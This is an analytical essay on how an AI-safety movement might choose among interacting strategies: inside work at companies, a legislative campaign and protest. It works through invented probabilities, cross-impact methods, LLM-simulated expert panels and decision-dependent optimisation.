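- Inside work lowers the campaign's chance by 0.06, because it reassures legislators.
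- Protest lowers the chance of inside work by 0.10, because it leads other companies to speed up.
- Protest either raises the campaign's chance by 0.10 or lowers it by 0.08, and nobody knows which.

This example assumes that these effects add up, that f(none) is zero, and that the outcomes are independent once the movement has chosen its set of strategies. If it pursues I and L, the campaign's chance of success is 0.14, so both fail with probability 0.70 × 0.86 = 0.602 and f(IL) is 0.398. If it pursues all three and protest hurts the law, the chances are 0.20, 0.06 and 0.05. All three then fail with probability 0.80 × 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.714, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.286.

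| Set | If the strategies had no effect on one another | If protest helps the law | If protest hurts the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| L | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| P | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| I and L | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| I and P | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| L and P | 0.240 | 0.335 | 0.164 |
| I, L and P | 0.468 | 0.422 | 0.286 |

Ignoring the effects gives an estimate of 0.468 for the full portfolio, which is too high by about 0.05 in one case and 0.18 in the other. In the worse case, the movement would do better with inside work alone.

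The value of protest in this table depends on which other strategies it is combined with. It is worth 0.05 by itself, −0.06 when added to inside work, and either 0.024 or −0.112 when added to the other two. A funder who scored each strategy separately and added the scores could not represent this.

### Separating redundancy from interference

The interaction term for I and L is 0.398 − 0.30 − 0.20 = −0.102. *Redundancy* accounts for 0.06 of this shortfall. Even if neither strategy affected the other, their joint value would be 0.44, which is 0.06 less than the sum of 0.30 and 0.20, because both would succeed 6% of the time when one success was enough. Interference accounts for the rest by lowering the joint value from 0.44 to 0.398. It reduces the campaign's chance of success by 0.06 but the movement's by only 0.042, because inside work succeeds anyway 30% of the time.

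The same split for the other pairs gives:

| Pair | Redundancy | Effect on one another | Interaction term | Change in log of failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and L | −0.060 | −0.042 | −0.102 | +0.072 |
| I and P | −0.015 | −0.095 | −0.110 | +0.134 |
| L and P, if protest helps | −0.010 | +0.095 | +0.085 | −0.134 |
| L and P, if protest hurts | −0.010 | −0.076 | −0.086 | +0.095 |

The first two pairs have nearly the same interaction term, but adding the campaign to inside work raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.398, while adding protest lowers it to 0.24. This follows from the break-even rule for two strategies, because the campaign's own chance of success is high enough to make up for the harm and protest's is not. The split can also help identify improvements, since a movement can do little about redundancy between two good strategies but may be able to reduce interference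 by changing how it pursues them.

The last column isolates interference in one step. When two strategies don't affect each other and their outcomes are independent, their failure probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add:

ln(0.70 × 0.80) = ln 0.70 + ln 0.80

Redundancy therefore contributes nothing on this scale. The remaining term for I and L is ln 0.602 − ln 0.70 − ln 0.80 = 0.072, so failure is 7.5% more likely than it would be without interference.

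Pharmacologists use the same calculation for drug combinations and call the neutral case *Bliss independence*. Demidenko and Miller (2019) illustrate it with cells in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*. If drug A leaves 70% of cells alive and drug B leaves 80%, and B works equally well on the cells that survived A, then 56% should survive both. Fewer survivors would indicate synergy, and more would indicate antagonism. A failed strategy corresponds to a surviving cell, so the 60.2% chance that both I and L fail indicates antagonism.

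Correlation can produce the same figure without any interference. *Drug Combinations*, a review of mathematical models, gives a version of Bliss's formula with a term r for how far the cells susceptible to one drug are also susceptible to the other. For chances of 0.30 and 0.20 it becomes

0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 × (1 − r)

At r = 1 the weaker drug adds nothing. At r = 0.3 the result is 0.398, the same as with interference, so somebody who knew only how often each set succeeded could not tell the two explanations apart. They could tell from the campaign's own record, because when inside work was under way the campaign would still succeed 20% of the time with correlation alone, but 14% of the time with interference.

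### When pairs are enough

With ten strategies there are 1,024 possible sets, too many to estimate a value for each. A model that includes only single strategies and pairs needs 56 numbers: one for doing nothing, ten for the single strategies and 45 for the interactions between pairs. It ignores any effect that appears only when three or more strategies run together.

In the invented example, this shortcut works well if protest helps the law but badly if protest hurts it. Adding the single values and the interaction terms predicts 0.423 for all three strategies in the first case, where the true value is 0.422, and 0.252 in the second, where the true value is 0.286. The second prediction is too low because the term for L and P measures their interaction in a movement that does no inside work, and damage to the campaign matters less when inside work might succeed anyway.

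Doing the same sum with logarithms of failure probabilities gives 0.428 and 0.281, so both errors are below 0.01. Pairwise interactions are more likely to be enough on a scale that already accounts for redundancy.

Studying strategies in pairs is not enough when there is a threshold. Suppose officials would keep meeting a lobbying group after a protest or an attack advertisement, but not after both. Someone who studied lobbying with protest, lobbying with advertisements, and protest with advertisements would find no interference in any pair. The interference would appear only when the movement used all three strategies. Ten strategies form 120 triples, too many to examine one by one, so it helps to know which strategies act on the same thing.

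### Drawing the causes

A *causal diagram* shows this by putting intermediate variables between the strategies and their outcomes. Each arrow has a sign: plus if more of the first thing leads to more of the second, and minus if it leads to less. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the sign of the whole effect. These are the paths in the invented example, with invented sizes that add up to the effects above:

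| Path | Signs | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Inside work → officials' trust in the companies → law | plus, minus | −0.06 |
| Protest → public support for a law → law | plus or minus, plus | +0.13 or −0.05 |
| Protest → officials' trust in campaigners → law | minus, plus | −0.03 |
| Protest → rivals' belief that the targeted company will slow down → success of inside work | plus, minus | −0.10 |

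The second and third paths add up to protest's total effect on the law, +0.10 or −0.08. The uncertainty is all in the arrow from protest to public support, which the studies of Just Stop Oil and Last Generation tried to measure. In the last path, rivals who expect the targeted company to slow down try to overtake it, which leaves its staff less time for safety work.

Setting out the paths helps prevent double counting. An analyst might ask one expert how protest would affect the law and get −0.08, then ask another about the loss of public support and get −0.05. Adding the two to get −0.13 would count the loss of support twice, because the first answer already includes it.

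A diagram can also show how to weaken an effect. If inside work hurts the campaign only by raising officials' trust in the companies, then persuading officials that the companies' safeguards are not enough would remove the −0.06 effect and raise the value of I and L together from 0.398 to 0.44. In the experiments on the energy nudge and the carbon tax, a similar warning restored support for the tax.

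The diagram should also include shared causes. For example, a serious AI accident could make both companies and legislators more willing to act. The accident would have arrows to both outcomes, but it would not add an arrow from one strategy to the other's outcome.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends drawing causal maps in groups, preferably with software that lets experts from different companies contribute anonymously. One map in the paper contains a feedback loop in which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation. To calculate anything from a loop, an analyst has to divide it into time steps, so that this year's regulation affects next year's public support. The paper also notes that causal maps do not usually include probabilities.

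### From Gordon's game to a computer program

*Cross-impact analysis* is a family of methods for turning experts' judgements about such effects into probabilities or scenarios. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to a game that he and Olaf Helmer designed for Kaiser Aluminum in 1966. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to see whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the probabilities of other events. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, but sometimes it was better to invest in a different event that would raise its probability.

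Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program in 1968. In a later version, experts first give each event an initial probability. They then answer the same question for every pair: if event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n? The question has to go both ways, so n events need n² − n answers. For ten events that is 90, twice the number of pairs, because one event may affect another without the reverse being true. The program then does the following:

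1. It picks an event at random and uses a random number to decide whether it occurs.
2. It adjusts the odds of the other events. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In Gordon's sample matrix, event 2 raises event 1 from a probability of 0.25 (odds of 0.33) to 0.60 (odds of 1.5), so whenever event 2 occurs, the program multiplies the odds of event 1 by 4.5.
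3. It repeats this until it has decided every event, then starts again, many times over. The share of runs in which an event occurs is its new probability.

Multiplying odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1, while adding effects to probabilities can easily push one outside that range. If the effects on the campaign in the invented example multiplied its odds, the full portfolio would be worth 0.406 instead of 0.422 if protest helped, and 0.302 instead of 0.286 if it hurt. Experts who agreed on every separate effect could therefore still disagree by 0.016 about the total if they combined the effects differently.

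The answers must also be consistent with one another. Suppose event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has a probability of 0.60. Then in 100 imagined futures they must occur together at least ten times, so the probability of n given m cannot be zero. Gordon shows it must lie between 0.17 and 0.83.

This test does not catch every contradiction. In his sample matrix, events 1 and 2 have initial probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40. The probability of event 1 rises to 0.60 if event 2 occurs, and the probability of event 2 rises to 0.50 if event 1 occurs. Both revised figures are within the limits. But if they are ordinary conditional probabilities, the first implies that the probability of both events occurring is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, while the second implies that it is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125.

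Both figures can be right if they describe causal effects, because event 2 might do more to bring about event 1 than the other way round. The question put to the experts does not make clear whether they should estimate causal effects or the probability of one event given the other. For the two farms that share a drought, an expert could correctly say that one harvest is likely to fail if the other does, but it would be a mistake to enter that figure in a model as harm one farm does to the other.

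For a strategy portfolio, experts should be asked about the effects of pursuing each strategy, not about events, because interference comes from *pursuing* a strategy, whether or not it succeeds. For example, a protest that achieves nothing can still anger legislators. It is therefore better to ask how the chance of passing a law would change if the movement protested and kept the rest of its plans the same.

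### Cross-impact balances

Many experts find it hard to give probabilities for questions like these. In 2001 the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed a method, *cross-impact balances*, that asks only for whole-number scores, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores describe how one factor's state affects another's. Here is a small invented matrix:

| If this is the case | Public support high | Public support low | Officials' trust high | Officials' trust low | Protest peaceful | Protest disruptive |
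|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support high | | | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public support low | | | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Officials' trust high | 0 | 0 | | | +2 | −2 |
| Officials' trust low | 0 | 0 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Protest peaceful | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | | |
| Protest disruptive | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 | | |

To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that its states give to each possible state of every factor. The scenario is consistent only if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than the one assumed. For example, suppose a scenario combines peaceful protest, high public support and low trust. Peaceful protest adds +2 to high trust and high public support adds +1, so high trust has a total of +3 and low trust has −3. The scenario is inconsistent because it assumes low trust, which has the lower total.

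Two of the eight possible scenarios pass. In one, protest is peaceful and support and trust are high. In the other, protest is disruptive and support and trust are low. If the scores are right, either situation could sustain itself, and a movement in the second would find it hard to get out of it by changing only one thing.

The method can also reveal indirect effects. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives an example with five people who may each agree with a proposal, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations of opinions are consistent. Neither Tom nor Ray influences the other directly, but they hold the same opinion in both combinations because the influence passes through a third person, Helen.

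The method cannot estimate how likely a scenario is, or how much a score of −2 lowers a chance of success. It could help a movement notice that protest and officials' distrust reinforce each other, but it could not have produced the table of eight sets above. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) also cites critics who say that the test may admit very few scenarios or none, and that such methods do not guarantee cautious estimates of risk.

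There is little evidence on how accurate these methods are. Koessler and Schuett looked for empirical studies of cross-impact analysis and found none. They still encourage AI companies to try it before important decisions, for instance to forecast how releasing a new model would affect competitors' releases and the founding of new companies. They also warn that simulations mostly cover the most likely scenarios and may leave out catastrophes.

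### Panels of simulated experts

Filling in a large matrix can take human experts months. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do this. The model played five experts on Germany's energy transition, who argued with one another and then had to agree. They chose 15 factors with three states each, then agreed a score and a level of confidence for the effect of each state on every state of the other factors, which made 1,890 scores in total.

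Ross and Ross published the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can check the reasoning behind a score. They also added random shocks to the scores to see which scenarios would survive. Both steps are useful, but neither shows that the scores are accurate, because a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong number, and adding random shocks to a wrong number doesn't correct it. Some of the shock sizes also came from the simulated panel itself. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel or with real outcomes.

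Ross later reused the matrix with greater uncertainty about the scores. When the simulation drew new scores at random in each period, from a range that widened over time, 2.8% of runs ended with high emissions. The share was at or near zero in the other kinds of run. In the same paper, he warned against "mistaking elicitation for identification", which means treating people's opinions about how a system works as measurements of it.

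In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly, though on single quantities instead of whole matrices. They asked panels to predict how well AI agents had done on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The panels ran on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The panels' predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results and were off by about five percentage points on average. Most of that accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks.

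They also repeated three human-expert studies with simulated panels. In one, experts estimated the chance that someone with an AI model's help would succeed in developing malware. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the two human panels by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated panels differed more from the human ones on long-range forecasts and on open-ended numbers, such as how many attackers there would be.

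Lorenz and Fritz had one finding that is especially relevant to cross-impact matrices, which consist entirely of conditional questions. In a study of ransomware, simulated experts estimated how much a victim would pay if the victim paid at all. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that the average payment was $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question already assumed payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the estimates came close to the human ones. They could spot the mistake because a human panel had answered the same question, but there will seldom be human answers to compare with all 90 estimates in a matrix of ten strategies.

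Agreement within a simulated panel is also weak evidence. When the same model played different experts, their first answers were 2.4 points apart on average, and only 0.5 points apart after they saw a summary of one another's views. When different models played the same expert, the answers were 4.8 points apart at first and still 4.4 afterwards. A panel of five experts played by one model is therefore poorly diversified. Individual simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

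### How a small error can reverse a decision

In the invented example, an error of five percentage points can change which set looks best. If protest helps the law, all three strategies together beat I and L as long as protest raises the campaign's chance of success by more than about 0.068. Suppose the true increase is 0.10 but the panel estimates 0.05. The full portfolio then appears to be worth 0.384, so the movement drops protest, even though the portfolio's true value is 0.422.

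Experts may also answer a slightly different question from the one the analyst intended. Gordon noticed in the early work on cross-impacts that some people judge each event in isolation, while others already allow for everything else they expect to happen. Suppose an expert knows that inside work is under way and therefore puts the campaign's chance of success at 0.14. If the analyst takes this as the campaign's chance without inside work and subtracts another 0.06, counting its effect twice, the value of I and L falls from 0.398 to 0.356. The analyst could avoid this by asking for the campaign's chance with and without inside work, then doing the subtraction.

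### Measuring interactions with experiments

Experiments could replace some of these opinions. To measure an interaction, researchers need a *factorial experiment*, which tests treatments in combination as well as alone. For two strategies, it has four groups: neither, A only, B only and both. The interaction shows up only in the fourth group, so comparing each strategy alone with neither is not enough.

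Demidenko and Miller use these four groups to test whether drugs interact. The group that gets neither drug shows how many cells would have died anyway. They also analysed a simpler experiment on water fleas exposed to nickel, copper or both. If the metals had acted independently, about 17% more of the fleas would have survived the combination. But each treatment had only three or four repetitions, and a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.17).

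Interactions are harder to detect than simple effects because the estimate combines the random errors of four groups. To have a good chance of detecting an interaction of 0.14 standard deviations, researchers would need about 6,400 people in four groups, compared with 1,600 for a simple effect of that size. With ten strategies, a full factorial experiment would have 1,024 groups. Researchers could estimate all 45 pairwise interactions with a well-chosen 128 of those groups, but only if interactions among three or more strategies are negligible.

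Ordinary comparisons also assume that treating one group doesn't affect the others. A *spillover* is an effect on people who were supposed to be untreated, and political strategies have many. Suppose a protest raises support for a law by 1 point in the city where it happens, where people meet the protesters, but lowers it by 3 points everywhere else, where people see only the news reports. Researchers who compared the city with the rest of the country would conclude that the protest had raised support by 4 points, when it had lowered national support.

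The usual remedy is to compare larger areas that have little contact with one another, such as regions with their own news media. Researchers can also vary how many towns in each region get the treatment and see what happens in the untreated towns. Neither method helps when all the strategies target the same national legislature, because every campaign affects the same few hundred legislators.

Researchers cannot repeat the history of a law with and without inside work, so they have to compare different campaigns. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the campaign's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.14, they would need to observe about 610 campaigns with inside work and 610 without, but a country may see only a handful of serious attempts to pass an AI law in a decade. Groups also choose their tactics to suit the circumstances. If they turn to protest when other methods are failing,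 protest will seem to cause failure even if it has no effect.

Researchers can still measure parts of a causal diagram. Survey experiments, which can include thousands of people, can show how protest changes public support, or how a company's safety framework changes what legislative staff think of a bill. The later arrows, from public support or officials' trust to the passage of a law, are much harder to test. If a protest lowers support by 2 points, the chance of a law might fall by 0.04 where legislators follow public opinion closely, and hardly at all where they don't. A movement will usually have to rely on judgement to estimate that last step, and should expect a range.

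## How to choose among strategies that affect each other

The movement in the invented example can choose any of eight sets of strategies, but it doesn't know whether protest would help or hurt its campaign for a law. Inside work and the campaign together have a 0.398 chance of success. Only using all three strategies can do better, and only if protest helps. The movement therefore only has to decide whether to add protest to the other two.

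### Four ways to decide about protest

These are the figures that matter for the decision:

| | If protest helps the law | If protest hurts the law | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside work and campaign | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.024 |
| Both, plus protest | 0.422 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.112 |

The most common method is to compare *expected values*. Let q be the chance that protest helps. Adding it pays if

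0.422q + 0.286(1 − q) > 0.398

which requires q to be above about 0.82. The threshold is high because the movement would gain 0.024 if protest helped but lose 0.112 if it hurt.

Someone who has no idea what q is might choose the set of strategies with the best worst-case result. This rule excludes protest, even if the movement is 99% sure that protest would help, so it ignores whatever evidence the movement has.

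A third method uses *regret*, the gap between the result of a choice and the result the best choice would have given in the same circumstances. If the movement leaves protest out and protest would have helped, its regret is 0.024. If it adds protest and protest hurts, its regret is 0.112. Choosing the smaller regret again means leaving protest out. But if protest could raise the chance of success to 0.55, leaving it out could cause a regret of 0.152. The regret rule would then lead the movement to add protest, while the worst-case rule would still lead it to leave protest out.

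The movement could also try to learn more before it decides. At even odds, it would leave protest out and have a 0.398 chance of success. If it could first learn for certain whether protest helps, it would add protest half the time, and its chance of success would be 0.5 × 0.422 + 0.5 × 0.398 = 0.410. The increase, about 0.012, is the *value of information*. It would be highest, at about 0.020, if q were 0.82, where adding protest and leaving it out give equal chances of success.

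Imperfect information can be worth nothing. If a study is right 80% of the time, a favourable result would raise q from even odds to only 0.80. That is still below the threshold, so the movement would leave protest out whatever the result. A study that was right 90% of the time would be worth about 0.005.

### Letting decisions change the odds

With two sets left to compare, anyone can do these sums by hand. With thirty possible strategies there are more than a billion sets, and an analyst needs an optimisation program. Most such programs look for the choice x that maximises

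Σ p(s) u(x, s)

where s is a scenario, p(s) is its probability and u(x, s) is the value of choice x in that scenario. The probabilities are fixed before the search begins, as Markowitz's were. When strategies affect one another, p(s) has to become p(s | x), a *decision-dependent probability*. The program then has to multiply two quantities that both change with x, which makes the best choice much harder to find.

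A decision can also affect what people know. Herrala, Ekholm and Oliveira (2023), in *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation*, illustrate the difference with a car engine. Maintaining the engine changes the probability that it will break down, while inspecting it only helps the owner decide whether maintenance is worthwhile. For the movement, a full protest campaign is like maintenance, an opinion survey is like inspection, and a small trial protest does some of both.

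In *Contingent Portfolio Programming for the Management of Risky Projects*, Gustafsson and Salo (2005) developed an influential method for choosing research projects whose returns depend on an uncertain future. In their example, a company can start either or both of two projects, then decide whether to continue them after seeing whether the market has moved up or down. The method requires the probabilities of the market's movements to be independent of the projects, a condition that isn't met when a strategy changes what legislators or rivals do.

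### How Decision Programming works

Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira (2019) removed that restriction in *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty*. Their method starts with an *influence diagram*, which resembles a causal diagram but has separate symbols for decisions, chance events and final values. An arrow into a chance event means that its probabilities depend on whatever the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker will know when making it. In the example with two projects, the researchers added arrows from the projects to the market.

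The movement's diagram would have three decisions, each with the options yes and no. It would have two chance events, which are whether protest helps or hurts and whether the movement succeeds. Success has a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. The method then has three steps:

1. List every *path*, meaning every combination of decisions and events. Here there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.
2. Multiply the probabilities of the chance events along each path, assuming that the movement makes the decisions on it. At even odds, the path in which the movement pursues all three strategies, protest helps and the movement succeeds has a probability of 0.5 × 0.422 = 0.211. Call this number p(s).
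3. Let the program choose the decisions. A path keeps its probability if the movement's decisions match those on the path, and otherwise its probability is zero.

The third step seems to require multiplying p(s) by the decisions, but simple inequalities achieve the same thing. Let zⱼ(s) be 1 if the movement makes the decision that path s contains at point j, and 0 if it doesn't. Let π(s) be the path's final probability. The program maximises the sum of π(s) times the value of each path, subject to

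π(s) ≤ p(s)

π(s) ≤ zⱼ(s) for every decision j

If the movement leaves protest out, the second inequality forces π(s) to zero for every path with protest. If the movement's decisions match the path, the program raises π(s) to p(s), because it is maximising and no value is negative. With all three strategies, the two successful paths add up to 0.211 + 0.143 = 0.354, the average in the table above. With only inside work and the campaign, the sum is 0.199 + 0.199 = 0.398.

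The program now contains only sums of variables, some of which must be 0 or 1. This is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which standard commercial software can solve. The method can also handle limited budgets and rules such as a maximum acceptable chance of a very bad outcome. If the movement ran a survey first, the analyst would add an arrow from the survey's result to the protest decision, and the solution would give a separate protest decision for each result.

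The method's main drawback is how quickly the number of paths grows. Salo and colleagues tested it on a structure under an uncertain load, where each of several people decides whether to reinforce the structure after seeing only their own measurement. Each extra person multiplies the number of paths by four. The program took about four and a half minutes on average with eight people and 29 minutes with nine. Those runs used a shortcut, an explicit requirement that the path probabilities add up to one. Without it, the program took more than two hours with eight people and could not solve the problem with nine in the seven hours allowed.

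There are two ways to slow this growth. Herrala and colleagues reformulate the problem by breaking the diagram into small overlapping clusters, so the program never has to list complete paths. Salo and colleagues suggest grouping similar projects and modelling only their combined effect. For instance, a model of a movement with twenty protest groups might include one decision about the overall level of disruption instead of twenty separate ones. The movement would then work out which groups could produce that level.

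Neither helps estimate the chances of success. Even the small example needs sixteen of them, one for each set of strategies in each of the two cases, and ten strategies would need 2,048. The software finds the best decision for the numbers it is given, even if they are bad guesses.

### A case study of Nordic steel companies

Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and colleagues (2018), in *Scenario-based portfolio model for building robust and proactive strategies*, found a way to use much vaguer judgements. In 2015 they worked with Nordic steel and engineering companies that were planning a shared digital platform for tracking steel from the mill to the finished building. In workshops, research managers from the companies described three possible futures for 2030: "Internet havens", "Fast transition" and "Stuck in tar". The managers also proposed 23 actions and scored how well each would do in each future.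 They thought seven could change which future came about.

The managers disagreed about which future was most likely, so instead of requiring exact probabilities, the researchers assumed only that each future had at least a 10% chance. The managers did agree on four statements about how particular actions would change these chances. One statement was that a certain action would make "Fast transition" at least twice as likely as "Stuck in tar".

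The researchers then discarded every *dominated* portfolio, meaning one that some other portfolio matched or beat under all the probabilities that fitted these statements. Of about 881,000 possible portfolios of up to eight actions, only 26 survived. Actions in all the surviving portfolios were "core" actions, which the companies should take. Those in none were "exterior", and those in only some were "borderline". In the invented example, inside work and the campaign are core and protest is borderline.

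Vilkkumaa and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if actions had no effect on the odds, and some of the advice changed:

| Action | Limit on number of actions | If actions cannot change the odds | If they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-focused development | 9 to 11 | In some of the best portfolios | In none |
| Partnering | 7 to 15 | In all | In some |
| Service business, certification, and speed and agility | 10 to 15 | In some | In all |

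Sector-focused development was well suited to the "Stuck in tar" future, but other good actions, such as lobbying on EU steel legislation, made that future less likely. This lowered the expected value of sector-focused development, though it would work just as well if that future arrived. Similarly, fire doors make fire insurance less valuable, but that isn't a reason to go without the doors.

When portfolios were limited to eight actions, the worst-case and regret rules picked the same one. The managers found the method easy to follow and decided to make small initial investments in borderline actions, which they could later expand or drop. But the scores were the managers' own opinions, and the study assumed that every action cost about the same. It did not follow the companies long enough to show whether the advice was good.

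The calculation was manageable because the managers' statements produced only seven different sets of odds. *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Pantuso and Hewitt, 2025) extends a standard optimisation method to problems with a similar structure, where possible decisions fall into groups and each group has its own probabilities. In tests on production planning, the extended method solved large problems much faster than a leading alternative.

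### When simple search is reliable

A simpler approach is *greedy search*, which starts with the best single strategy and keeps adding whichever one helps most until none helps. In the invented example, it would find the best set in both cases. It would choose inside work first, then the campaign, and would add protest only if protest helped the law.

Whether a simple search can be trusted depends largely on the signs of the interactions. In a model with only single strategies and pairs, let vₖ be the value of strategy k alone and wᵢₖ its interaction term with strategy i. Adding k to a set S then changes the total by

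vₖ + Σ wᵢₖ

where the sum covers every strategy i already in S. If no interaction term is positive, this gain can only stay the same or shrink as S grows. Mathematicians call a function with this property *submodular*. The invented example is submodular if protest hurts the law, because all three interaction terms are then negative.

In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible value when a function is submodular and the number of items one can choose is limited. But their guarantee also requires that adding an item never reduces the total, and interference between strategies can violate that condition. Suppose one strategy has a 0.30 chance of success but makes every other strategy fail, while three others have a 0.25 chance each and do not affect one another. Greedy search picks the 0.30 strategy and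 stops, although the other three together have a 0.58 chance of at least one success.

In 2012, Niv Buchbinder and colleagues published a different method for submodular functions whose value can fall when a strategy is added. It considers each strategy once, comparing the benefit of adding it to a growing set with the benefit of removing it from a shrinking one. It then chooses at random whether to keep the strategy, with odds based on those two benefits. On average, the method achieves at least half the best possible value if the number of strategies is unlimited and no set has a negative value. This guarantee may not apply to a pairwise estimate of the chance of success, which can be negative even though the chance itself cannot.

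These guarantees don't hold when some interactions are positive. Suppose that drafting a law and building a coalition to pass it are worth 0.02 each alone but 0.40 together, and that a third strategy is worth 0.05 and doesn't interact with either. A movement that can pursue only two strategies and uses greedy search will start with the third, add one of the others and end up with 0.07 instead of 0.40. In the invented example, the campaign and protest interact positively if protest helps the law. Greedy search still finds the best set there, though this wasn't guaranteed. With ten strategies or fewer, a computer can check every possible set, since there are at most 1,024.

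### When the range of uncertainty depends on the choice

*Robust optimisation* extends the worst-case rule to cases where people know something about the odds. They specify a range of plausible probabilities and choose the option that does best under the least favourable probabilities in that range. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, showed how to solve such problems when the range depends on the decision.

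Suppose the chance of protest helping the law is between 0.50 and 0.90 if anyone can join, and between 0.85 and 0.95 if organisers choose and train the participants. At the bottom of each range, using all three strategies is worth 0.354 with open protest and 0.402 with trained protesters. Leaving protest out is worth 0.398, so the movement should include protest only if it trains the participants. An analyst who used a single range of 0.50 to 0.95 for both kinds of protest would have rejected both.

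The extra realism makes the calculation harder. Luo and Mehrotra cite a proof that even simple problems of this type are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, asked whether the effort is worth it. They studied two test problems. In the first, a shop sets prices and orders stock before it knows the demand. In the second, a company chooses where to open facilities, and customers are more likely to use a service that is nearby. For each problem, they compared a model in which decisions affected demand with one in which they didn't, and tested both models' decisions on new simulated data.

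Modelling the effect reduced average costs by up to 11% for the shop and 7% for the facilities, but the calculations took 2 to 25 times as long. The benefit was larger when prices had a stronger effect on average demand, but it hardly depended on how strongly prices affected the variability of demand. The model without the effect also overestimated how well the chosen decisions would turn out, and including the effect reduced this overestimate by up to 65%. People who choose strategies face the same problem, because the set with the highest estimated value is often one whose value they have overestimated.

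The simulated customers in these tests responded to prices exactly as the more complex model assumed. But a movement has to guess how legislators will respond to a protest, and a wrong guess could cancel out the benefit of modelling that response. The results therefore support modelling effects that are strong and fairly well understood, and give less reason to model weak or speculative ones.

### What to try first

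A movement can choose some strategies now and others later. *A Node Formulation for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Pantuso, 2021) models a series of decisions, each of which changes the probabilities that apply to the next. Its test case is a football club choosing players whose future market value depends partly on the team they play for. In the simplest version of the problem, one can start with the final decision, work out the best choice in each situation that might arise, and move back one decision at a time.

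Reasoning backwards favours starting with strategies that are easy to reverse. Suppose the movement begins inside work and the campaign, and holds a trial protest that reveals whether protest helps. If it helps, the movement keeps protesting and has a 0.422 chance of success. If not, the movement stops protesting, but some harm may last. If protest is as likely to help as not, the trial is worth holding only if the lasting harm lowers the chance of success by less than 0.024. If even a small protest would permanently convince rivals to speed up, the trial would cause most of the damage it was meant to prevent.

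Whether a strategy is reversible depends on how others react to it. A government can cancel a missile shield, but its rivals may keep the weapons they built in response, as the United States kept its multiple-warhead missiles.

Strategies that close off others should usually come later. In the carbon tax experiments, for instance, the nudge weakened support for the tax, but the tax did not weaken support for the nudge. A movement that wants both a binding law and voluntary standards may therefore do better to ask for the law first. Waiting can also be risky, since an opportunity to pass a law may not last.

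Preparing backup plans can make waiting more useful. Jin (2024) studied problems, such as choosing research projects, in which early decisions determine what people learn. The paper describes an exact method for preparing a small number of backup plans before the information arrives. The movement might prepare two plans, one for each result of its trial, so that it could act quickly on either.

It also helps to decide in advance when the movement would drop a strategy, because people who have put months of work into one will find reasons to continue. A stopping rule needs a measurement precise enough to trust. Suppose the movement will end its protests if support for the law falls by two points between two polls of 1,000 people. If support is near 50% and hasn't changed, chance alone would produce a fall that large almost one time in five. Reducing false alarms to one in forty would take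 about 4,800 people per poll, and a true fall of exactly two points would still trigger the rule only half the time.

Someone who isn't running the strategy should probably apply the rule. Anthropic, for example, set the triggers in its own safety framework, so it was free to rewrite them.

### When nobody is in charge

So far we have assumed that a single movement chooses the whole set of strategies, but separate groups usually run inside work, campaigns and protests. Decision Programming can plan for people who cannot communicate, such as those who each measure the load separately. However, it assumes that they share one goal and will follow the plan, and a campaign group cannot order protesters to stay at home.

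A funder can predict what other groups will do and choose its best response. If a protest goes ahead and hurts the law's chances, the campaign adds only 0.046 to the chance of success, compared with 0.098 if nobody protests. The funder might then find a better use for the money. Persuading the protesters to hold off would add 0.112, more than the campaign itself adds.

Even groups that share a goal and care about one another's success can do harm when each decides alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. It arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects them all. The most optimistic actor decides whether it happens, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefit.

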